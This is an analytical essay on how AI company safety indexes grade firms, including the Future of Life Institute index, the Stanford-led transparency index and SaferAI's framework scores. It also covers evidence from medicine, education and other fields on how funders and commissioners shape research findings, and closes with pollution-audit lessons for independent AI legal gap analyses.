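Because each domain has equal weight, some indicators affect the overall score more than others. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator makes up 4.2 percent of the overall score, while each current harms indicator makes up 1.9 percent.

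### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Answered survey | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D- or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- or D |
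| xAI | No | F (0.65) | F | F | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The last column is a recalculation that averages the other five domains. The institute publishes exact overall scores but only letter grades for each domain, so some of the recalculated results are uncertain. The calculation assumes that the institute rounds domain scores down, as it does overall scores. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ because it falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

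Leaving existential safety out of the grades raises Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI to a C+. The order of the first four companies doesn't change, and DeepSeek and Mistral still fail. The middle of the ranking is less stable. Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 points apart, and both finish ahead of Meta on current harms alone. Reviewers marked Meta down partly for harm to children.

Existential safety means preparedness for extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Under the institute's standard, companies should ideally have research plans "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon, and an A requires "quantitative safeguards". Staff had recorded on the sheets that none of the nine companies had a public quantitative safety plan, so an A was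 practically impossible before any reviewer began.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, publicly described an even higher standard in Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition. He asked for proof that companies could cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which no company is close to providing. He took the figure from nuclear reactor requirements.

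A standard that no company can meet is still informative, because if companies are building systems they describe as potentially catastrophic, the public has good reason to know that none has shown how it would control them. But the low grades mostly reflect an unsolved research problem. They are weaker evidence that a particular company is careless, since a careful company couldn't have earned a good grade either.

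The finding that companies have weakened their promises to pause is stronger, because anyone can check it without relying on the grades. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its safety framework that it "would" pause development or deployment if safeguards fell behind. The second version said its response "may involve" a pause, and the latest versions contain no such commitment. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened their promises too. Anthropic's defence, which doesn't dispute the change, is that the danger depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company could be counterproductive.

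### What the institute wants and what the reviewers control

In a two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety and that it hopes to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute also wants new laws. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million to rally support for regulating AI, starting in five US states. Around the same time, according to Dawn, its president, Max Tegmark, promoted a declaration whose demands included criminal liability for technology executives if their products cause serious harm.

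Low grades help this campaign. When the institute released the previous edition, Tegmark used the occasion to complain that US AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants".

Outside reviewers protect against one kind of bias. The institute can't by itself give an F to a company it dislikes, and reviewers can ignore indicators they consider unfair or criticise the method. One reviewer called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute published the remark.

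The reviewers had no control over several other choices:

- the companies, domains and indicators
- the equal weight of the six domains
- the wording of the grading scales
- the evidence on the sheets and how staff described it

Some of that wording was far from neutral. The existential safety sheet given to reviewers said that Anthropic had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". Three of the ten information sharing indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or taking positions close to its own. Two of them are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute backs. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The third indicator is how the company engages with AI safety laws.

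The third probably matters most, because the grading scale for the whole domain reserves an A for companies that advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards". A company with excellent safety practices that lobbied against new laws could not get an A under that description. Lobbying arguably belongs in the grade, since a company's promises are harder to trust if it fights every outside check. But a reader who wants to know how safely a company operates would have to separate its practices from its lobbying.

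The institute also chose the reviewers, selecting them for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". That may be accurate for financial conflicts, but commitment to a cause can also be a conflict of interest. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several panellists share significant concerns about advanced AI. People who study a danger often worry about it, so their concern doesn't discredit them, but a panel with more sceptics might have graded existential safety differently.

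Readers can't test that, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be candid about powerful companies, but it also hides how much the reviewers disagreed and whether one or two strict graders lowered an average.

Letting reviewers weight the indicators themselves can also make grades uneven. The institute added an indicator on military use in this edition. xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints", but reviewers explicitly weighed military use only when they discussed Anthropic, which keeps some limits on such work. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much military use lowered Anthropic's grade or whether it lowered xAI's.

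### Poor practice or poor disclosure

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all of them except Alibaba received failing grades. The five companies that answered averaged 1.8 overall, and the other four averaged 0.6. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish "poor transparency" from poor strategy and implementation.

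Some of the index's scores clearly measure disclosure. Staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items and gave 0 out of 10 to any item they had no information about. Google DeepMind has no public policy, but Google described a policy in the survey and averaged 5.6, close to the 5.7 for Anthropic's published policy. DeepSeek averaged 0, as did Z.ai, which answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. Mistral, which says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, averaged 0.5. These low scores don't show that employees at the three companies lack protection.

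The same problem affects the existential safety domain. One of its indicators is the number of published safety papers, so companies get no credit there for unpublished work, as in the audits of company research.

The direct penalty for ignoring the survey is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten information sharing indicators equally, a company that got 0 instead of 4 on the survey indicator would lose 0.4 points in that domain and about 0.07 overall. That would be just enough to explain xAI's F instead of a D-, but DeepSeek and Mistral would have failed anyway.

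The current harms domain is a better test of whether non-disclosure explains the low grades, because it relies heavily on reported incidents and on safety benchmarks that outsiders run. With each letter counted at its lowest value, the companies that answered average 1.8 on current harms and the four that didn't average 0.6, the same as in the overall scores. If non-disclosure were the main reason, those four should score much better on current harms than they do overall. This suggests that non-disclosure isn't the whole explanation, but the check is rough because it covers only nine companies, and reviewers who had seen nearly empty sheets in other domains may have become harsher.

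The four companies also differ from each other. Alibaba got a C- for current harms, well above Meta, which did answer the survey. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected, so its low overall grade probably owes more to missing information than to poor performance. Mistral and xAI failed on current harms as well. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Not answering may have lowered its grade, although staff reused its earlier answers on whistleblowing. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create child sexual abuse material and fake nude images.

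Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. It releases models that anyone can download and modify, and argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers preventing people from removing a model's safeguards, which is much harder once they have the model. But the institute also credits open models for giving outside researchers deep access. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which it agreed to do when it signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

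Tegmark told Axios that the rising response rate "shows that they care". It may equally show that companies dislike bad grades, which is how reputational pressure is supposed to work. But a company can raise its score by describing its practices better without changing them. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Scores from Stanford and SaferAI

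*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led team (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of this problem by measuring only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

In this index, too, a company's effort affects its score. The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports and compiled the information themselves for six that didn't. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, though Anthropic outscored OpenAI without submitting one.

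The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as deteriorating transparency. But they had also substantially revised the indicators and changed which companies they scored, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

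University researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper's disclosure, the team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The non-profit SaferAI examines a narrower subject in more depth. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

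Those percentages depend on the benchmark. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. If 54 percent counted as full marks, Anthropic would score 63 percent and the median company 33 percent, and the ranking would not change. The original benchmark suits someone who thinks AI companies should be as careful as nuclear operators, while the one based on peers suits someone who wants to know what a company could promise today.

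SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular judgement. The study covers only written commitments, and a company may do less or more than it has promised. It also leaves out companies without a framework. The Future of Life Institute includes such companies and marks them down, so adding more of them would lower its average score but leave SaferAI's unchanged.

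| | Future of Life Institute | Stanford-led index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Safety practices in six domains | Public disclosure | Written safety frameworks |
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Benchmark | Scales from A to F that the institute wrote | 100 items to disclose | Practice in other high-risk industries |
| Highest score | C+ (Anthropic) | 95 out of 100 (IBM) | 34 percent (Anthropic) |

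The rankings agree most about which companies belong at the top and bottom. Anthropic leads both the institute's index and SaferAI's, and it finishes ahead of OpenAI and Meta in the Stanford-led index. Mistral and xAI are near the bottom of both the institute's ranking and the Stanford-led one. The institute's agreement with SaferAI is weaker evidence than it appears, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and used its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. The Stanford-led index is a more independent check, but it covers only transparency.

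In between, the order depends more on what each index measures. The institute places OpenAI above Google DeepMind, but the Stanford-led index rates Google as more transparent than OpenAI. DeepSeek fails the institute's test but finishes in the middle group for transparency. IBM, which ranks highest for transparency, doesn't appear in the institute's index.

The institute's top rankings have been similarly stable over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. The order was the same, and Anthropic's score was almost identical. This consistency makes the ranking more credible, but it also suggests that a year of reputational pressure changed the leader's score very little.

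Pressure has sometimes led companies to disclose more. When the Stanford-led team first asked companies for reports in 2024, each company revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 results suggest that these gains can be temporary.

### The industry's account of itself

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, it analysed the common elements of companies' safety frameworks in 2024 but gave no scores. Because it didn't measure the frameworks against a benchmark, it had no shortfall to report. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the evaluation group METR, which are outside the industry, also described the frameworks without scoring them.

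The forum has also reported on an agreement among its members to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum announced in February 2026 that members had "successfully shared" such information, but it did not reveal which companies took part or what kinds of incident they discussed. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether members exchange warnings every week or have done so only once.

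Individual companies also describe themselves favourably. In the institute's survey, Anthropic reported that it had "substantially implemented" its safety framework, while SaferAI gave the same kind of document 34 percent. Both assessments could be accurate, because a company can keep most of its promises even if they fall well short of those made in aviation or nuclear power.

Wan and colleagues found that the five forum members all scored in the middle of their transparency index, and suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, report cards may do more to discourage very poor disclosure than to encourage excellent disclosure.

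## What studies of sponsored research show about funders and findings

Measuring how much commissioners affect AI gap analyses would require many analyses of the same question, including some from organizations with no stake in the answer. ACT, Good Ancestors, the Future of Life Institute and the other commissioners mostly asked different questions, and each had its own aims. Comparing their findings therefore can't separate the effect of the commissioner from that of the question.

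The link between funders and findings is easier to study in medicine than in AI risk gap analysis. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool. Researchers can therefore sort the trials by funder and compare the results. Education researchers have done the same with evaluations of school programmes. This evidence is relevant to AI because people who run trials and evaluations make choices similar to a gap analyst's, such as which material to include and how much evidence is enough.

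### Reviews of passive smoking and sugary drinks

A literature review is the closest parallel to a gap analysis, since a reviewer also reads a collection of documents and judges what they show as a whole. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 (37 percent) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors known to have received tobacco industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities wrote 29 of the 39.

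Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what the study was testing. Barnes and Bero then checked whether quality, peer review, topic, year or industry ties predicted a review's conclusion. Only industry ties did, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

The figure of 88.4 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean authors with ties were 88 times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. If 10 percent of the other authors did so, their odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives almost 10 to 1, or about 91 percent, so authors with ties would be nine times as likely. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower bound would raise 10 percent to 65 percent.

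Since quality didn't predict the conclusion, a reader could not have spotted the misleading reviews by looking for careless work. Ten reviews wrongly called passive smoking harmless although their authors had no known industry ties, so the absence of known ties didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, found a similar pattern in reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. They identified 17 systematic reviews with 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing about the authors' funding, and a third recorded any declared ties to food companies.

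| Authors' ties to food companies | Found that sugary drinks may cause weight gain | Found no such link, or too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| None | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Reviews with ties were five times as likely to fall in the last column. But the sample is small, and if one more of the 12 conclusions without ties had fallen in that column, the ratio would have been 3.3. The one review with ties that found a link had a declared connection to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. Judging by its name, the institute had less reason than a soda company to defend sugary drinks.

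Four of the five industry-linked reviews in the last column called the evidence that sugary drinks are harmful inconclusive or too flawed to rely on, but didn't claim that the drinks were harmless. Gibson's 2008 review, which had ties to a European beverage association, found it "difficult to draw definitive conclusions". In 2006, Malik and colleagues, who had no such ties, accepted that more research was needed but thought there was already enough evidence for public health measures. Reviewers who agree on what the studies found can still disagree in this way if they require different amounts of proof for a policy. Australia's Productivity Commission and its critics disagreed in much the same way about whether to prove a legal gap before regulating AI.

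Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues found that the searches for two industry-funded reviews and two reviews without industry ties had missed studies that were available at the time.

Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks show a similar pattern. In *Correction*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) reported that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food industry conflicts reached favourable conclusions, against 1 of 9 by authors without them. The original article had misprinted the second figure as 4 of 9, which would have cut the ratio between the two rates from 7.4 to 1.8. They counted both disclosed and undisclosed conflicts, whereas the sugary drinks study relied on what authors declared.

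Researchers probably chose to study tobacco and soft drinks because they already suspected industry influence there. The size of the effect in those two fields is therefore a poor guide to its size in a typical field, and it is not good evidence that industry-funded AI gap analyses are five times as likely as others to find existing law adequate.

### Drug trials and school programmes

A wider sample gives a smaller effect. In 2017, a review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a summary by the review's publisher, Cochrane, reports that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for the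 first figure and low quality for the second.

Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments fairly. They did better on blinding, or keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks can't explain the industry bias. A company could, for example, run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. A gap analyst could likewise apply a coding rule perfectly to documents that leave out the most relevant laws.

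The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Reading only the summary is therefore riskier when the sponsor has a stake. This risk can also arise with gap analyses, since sponsors may summarize the findings for the public, as the Legal Services Board did with its contractor's.

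The average also hides large differences between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found an association with positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association.

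The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those funded by industry and others. Bias may not be the main reason for these high rates. Companies tend to pay for large trials only after a drug has shown promise, and doctors may cite successes more than failures.

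Funders are hard to compare because a sponsor may get better results by having a better product. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues addressed this problem in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020) by comparing evaluations of the same school programme. Studies that the programme's developer had carried out or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies did. The abstract of the full article, reproduced in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), confirms that the difference did not arise simply because the developers' programmes were more effective.

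This design is the most useful model for AI because it holds the subject constant and changes the commissioner. In the AI equivalent, ACT and Good Ancestors would each commission a review of the same law on the same risk.

Comparisons of this kind are scarce even in education. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which describes a 2019 draft of the study, counts 96 independent evaluations and 73 by developers, but only 18 programmes had both. The developers' group included evaluations by outside researchers whom the developer had hired, so the overall average doesn't show whether hiring an outsider reduces the bias. Readers would want to know that about a contractor such as o-x.ai.

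Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers bury disappointing results. A government or foundation that funds an independent study usually expects a report whatever the outcome, while a developer can keep a failure private. Two other practices have close parallels in gap analysis:

- Some evaluators leave out inconvenient students. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that dropped struggling pupils from the group using the programme if they didn't finish it, but kept such pupils in the comparison group. The programme looked better because of who was counted, as a sector can look neglected when a study leaves out the general laws that cover it.
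- Developers often write their own tests. Cheung and Slavin examined 645 education studies and found effects about twice as large on measures the experimenters had made as on independent ones. A test written for a programme may be a fair measure of what it teaches, but it can miss whether pupils read better in general. The Future of Life Institute's grading scales raise the same problem, since they reward companies for taking positions the institute favours.

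Wolf told The Hechinger Report that some cases probably involved fraud, but that most developers were proud of their products and wanted a study that "puts the best face forward". Someone who has spent years campaigning for an AI law could likewise want a study that presents the evidence for it in the best light.

### Researchers with a cause

Advocacy groups and academics can have a stake in a result even when they don't stand to profit from it. In 2010, the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison used the term "white hat bias" for distortion that serves ends people consider righteous. A researcher who wants to protect children from obesity might overstate the evidence against soda, and one who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe might overstate a gap in the law.

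Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether bias among independent researchers could explain their result. They thought this less likely, partly because food companies want to sell food, while researchers want knowledge at best and a better career at worst. This argument overlooks researchers who are committed to a cause. Their other argument was stronger because it relied on evidence about the drinks. The two largest and best trials in children, along with a newer review, supported the link between the drinks and weight gain.

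*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments that provide evidence that political views affect how researchers judge each other's work. In one, psychologists reviewed versions of a manuscript about student activists that differed only in whether the conclusion reported higher or lower well-being among the activists. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being. In the other, Norwegian researchers judged a study's design to be better when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. The experimenters assigned the conclusions at random in both cases, so other differences between the manuscripts can't explain the ratings.

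Borjas and Breznau examined whether researchers' views affect the results they produce. They reused data from an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers were asked whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

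On average, the 31 pro-immigration teams found a slightly positive effect on support (0.014), and the nine anti-immigration teams found a slightly negative one (−0.019). The difference of 0.033 is small, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size.

They attributed most of the adjusted difference to five choices of method, each of which resembles a choice in a gap analysis.

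| Choice in the immigration study | Similar choice in a gap analysis |
|---|---|
| Combine attitudes to jobs, health and other programmes into one measure, or keep them apart | Merge risk categories or split them |
| Measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by yearly arrivals | Count mentions of a risk or legal duties |
| Use every country in the survey or only some | Include general law or only AI-specific documents |
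| Include the 2016 survey or stop earlier | Choose the cut-off date |
| Use a model that allows for differences between countries and years, or a simpler one | Weight documents by importance or count them equally |

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates it produced to get the result a team could expect from choosing it. The combinations that pro-immigration teams chose had expected results 0.058 higher than those that anti-immigration teams chose. The five choices therefore account for 68 percent of the 0.085 difference between the two groups. With another measure of teams' views, the share was 54 percent.

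These percentages are less reliable than they look. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. In those cases the "expected" result is just the average of what the same side found, so it includes the effect of anything else those teams did differently, and the teams made many more than five decisions.

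### A dispute over the same data

The main finding is also in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argued that they depended on a coding error. The error effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

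The problem is the adjustment for academic discipline, which in effect compares teams only with others in the same disciplinary category. A team alone in its category has no others to compare it with, so its views and results add nothing to the estimate. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the four teams were alone in their categories, and the effect disappeared under definitions of discipline that brought them back into the comparison.

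In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction. They also noted that they had acknowledged the small sample in their original paper.

In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) observed that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggested that the critics might be biased too. That record could also arise if the two mostly check papers they already doubt, or publish only when they find a problem. Either way, it doesn't affect whether four teams dropped out of the estimate, which anyone can check in the data.

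Both sides repeated the analysis with many other methods and got nearly opposite answers. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found an effect of ideology in 88 percent of them, using a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found it in three, the original version and two close variants. The 883 versions were all combinations of methods from the original paper, so they could share its weaknesses. A re-coding test of a gap analysis could have the same problem if the original analyst chose all the alternatives.

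The experiment is weak evidence that ideology shapes results, because the effect depends so much on one adjustment. It also included only nine anti-immigration teams, too few to rule out an effect. There is much stronger evidence that answers vary between analysts, since no two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of results from the same data and question. A commissioner of an AI gap analysis could therefore probably find a competent analyst whose honest methods lead to the answer the commissioner prefers.

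### Company influence on AI research

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies already influence the evidence on their products in the ways tobacco and soda companies did. They base this on history and examples and don't measure how large the influence is.

One of their examples concerns the threshold for statistical significance. Researchers at Meta used a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Joint studies with outside academics on the 2020 US election, which looked for possible harms, used a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of outcomes tested. One estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The adjusted *p*-value was 0.076, so the study reported no significant effect, though the same value would have counted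 as significant in the well-being study.

Each threshold is defensible by itself, and correcting for many tests is good practice. Meta's interests would explain the difference, but so would the fact that different teams worked on the studies. The example is good evidence that the benchmark can determine the finding, but weaker evidence about why someone chose that benchmark.

In a second example, researchers at Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, and found that people engaged less with a post once it had a note. But most sharing had happened before the notes appeared, so a study of total sharing would have found a much smaller benefit.

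Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already favour it and does not interfere with their work. The money helps those scientists publish more and rise to senior positions, so their views become more prominent without anyone having to change a result.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded about 9 percent of the papers in 2022, down from a peak of 11 percent in 2020. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none.

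Company-funded papers also tended to cite recent work and were somewhat more likely to cite each other. None of this shows that their findings favour the companies. Companies may fund the strongest teams or the most popular subjects, and either would bring more citations. The higher citation counts matter for gap analyses mainly because a widely cited paper is more likely to shape the list of risks that later analysts use.

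*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made a more direct accusation, pointing out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and Together.ai.

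In October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues added a disclaimer acknowledging that several authors had "unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and stating that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the disclaimer still did not name the affiliations. They are right that a policymaker should have known about them, because future AI rules could affect all of the companies involved, and a reader can't work out which author might gain from which recommendation without the names.

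But the missing disclosures don't settle whether the standard of evidence should be high. Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of three calls for caution came from the AI debate and which from old disputes over tobacco and climate change. The quotations sound alike, but a call for more evidence can be sensible in one dispute and a delaying tactic in another, depending on what people already know.

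The three critics' more persuasive objections concern the proposal itself. They argue that waiting for proof can prevent anyone from gathering it, since companies may disclose what they know only if regulators require them to. They also point out that the first milestone in the 2024 article, a taxonomy of risks, arguably already existed in the MIT database. Neither objection depends on who employs the authors. One of the critics, David Krueger, has a public commitment of his own on AI risk, but that doesn't weaken either objection.

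### What an average says about one study

An average sponsor effect describes a group of studies. If 60 of 100 independent drug studies found that a product works, the Cochrane figure of 1.27 would imply that about 76 of 100 sponsored studies do too. About 60 of those 76 favourable results would be expected at the independent rate, so a reader who dismissed them all would discard far more ordinary findings than excess ones. The average also doesn't show which 16 are the excess.

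A difference between two groups' findings does not show which group is closer to the truth. Tobacco-funded reviewers were wrong because passive smoking does cause disease, which researchers established by studying smoke and illness, not the reviewers' funding. If the evidence had shown that passive smoking was harmless, the same funding pattern would have meant that the independent reviewers were the biased ones.

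Industrial selection makes the average even harder to interpret. Suppose that five of ten analysts believe existing law covers AI well and five believe it doesn't. An industry group pays four of the first five to publish, and only one of the other five finds a funder. Four of the five published studies then find the law adequate. The funding didn't change any analyst's conclusions or make any study worse, but anyone who counts the studies will get a false picture of expert opinion. The same would happen in reverse if only AI safety donors were paying.

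A commissioner's aims are still useful information when a reader can't check the work. In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks, before seeing any study, that there is a 50 percent chance a legal gap is real. An independent analyst would report the gap 80 percent of the time if it exists and 20 percent if it doesn't. A campaign group that favours regulation would report it 95 percent of the time if it exists and 60 percent if it doesn't.

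| Who reports | Chance the gap is real after a report of a gap | Chance the gap is real after a report of no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analyst | 80% | 20% |
| Campaign group | 61% | 11% |

The campaign group's report of a gap raises the chance that one exists from 50 to 61 percent, which makes it weaker evidence than the independent report. If the same group reports no gap, that is stronger evidence than the same finding from an independent analyst, because the group had an incentive to find one. The reverse is true of a trade association that opposes new rules, whose admission that a gap exists would be the strongest evidence. For example, ACT acknowledges that courts haven't settled whether AI developers owe a duty of care to people further down the chain.

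These percentages matter less when a reader can check a claim directly, as a lawyer can with Good Ancestors' claims about gaps in Australian law. Finding a law that already covers the supposed gap would disprove the claim, and a thorough search that found none would support it, regardless of the charity's honesty or its desire for a new law.

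## What would make a gap analysis credibly independent

A commissioner can't prove that it kept its own interests out of a gap analysis, but it can give up some of the control that would let it influence the result. The best evidence that this helps comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

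Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

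*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of another arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They changed the rules in four ways for about half of the factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements also earned more.

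Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a report, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

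Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which weakens the argument that a commissioner only needs to hire a reputable contractor.

Honest audits also cost more. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements. The flat fee was 45,000. In a gap analysis, a budget too small to pay for a search of general law would be a similar warning sign.

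### What carries over to documents

A fund for AI gap analyses could copy much of this. Governments, companies and charities would pay into it, and it would pick a team at random from a qualified list for each question. This would stop a trade association from choosing a team whose usual methods favour existing law, or a campaign group from choosing one whose methods favour new law. The team also wouldn't have to please its funders to get its next job.

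The fund could also ask a second team to code a random fifth of the documents without seeing the first team's scores. In the US federal study, that would be about 137 of the 684 documents. If the first team had wrongly marked ten documents as not covering a risk, the second team's sample would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one of them.

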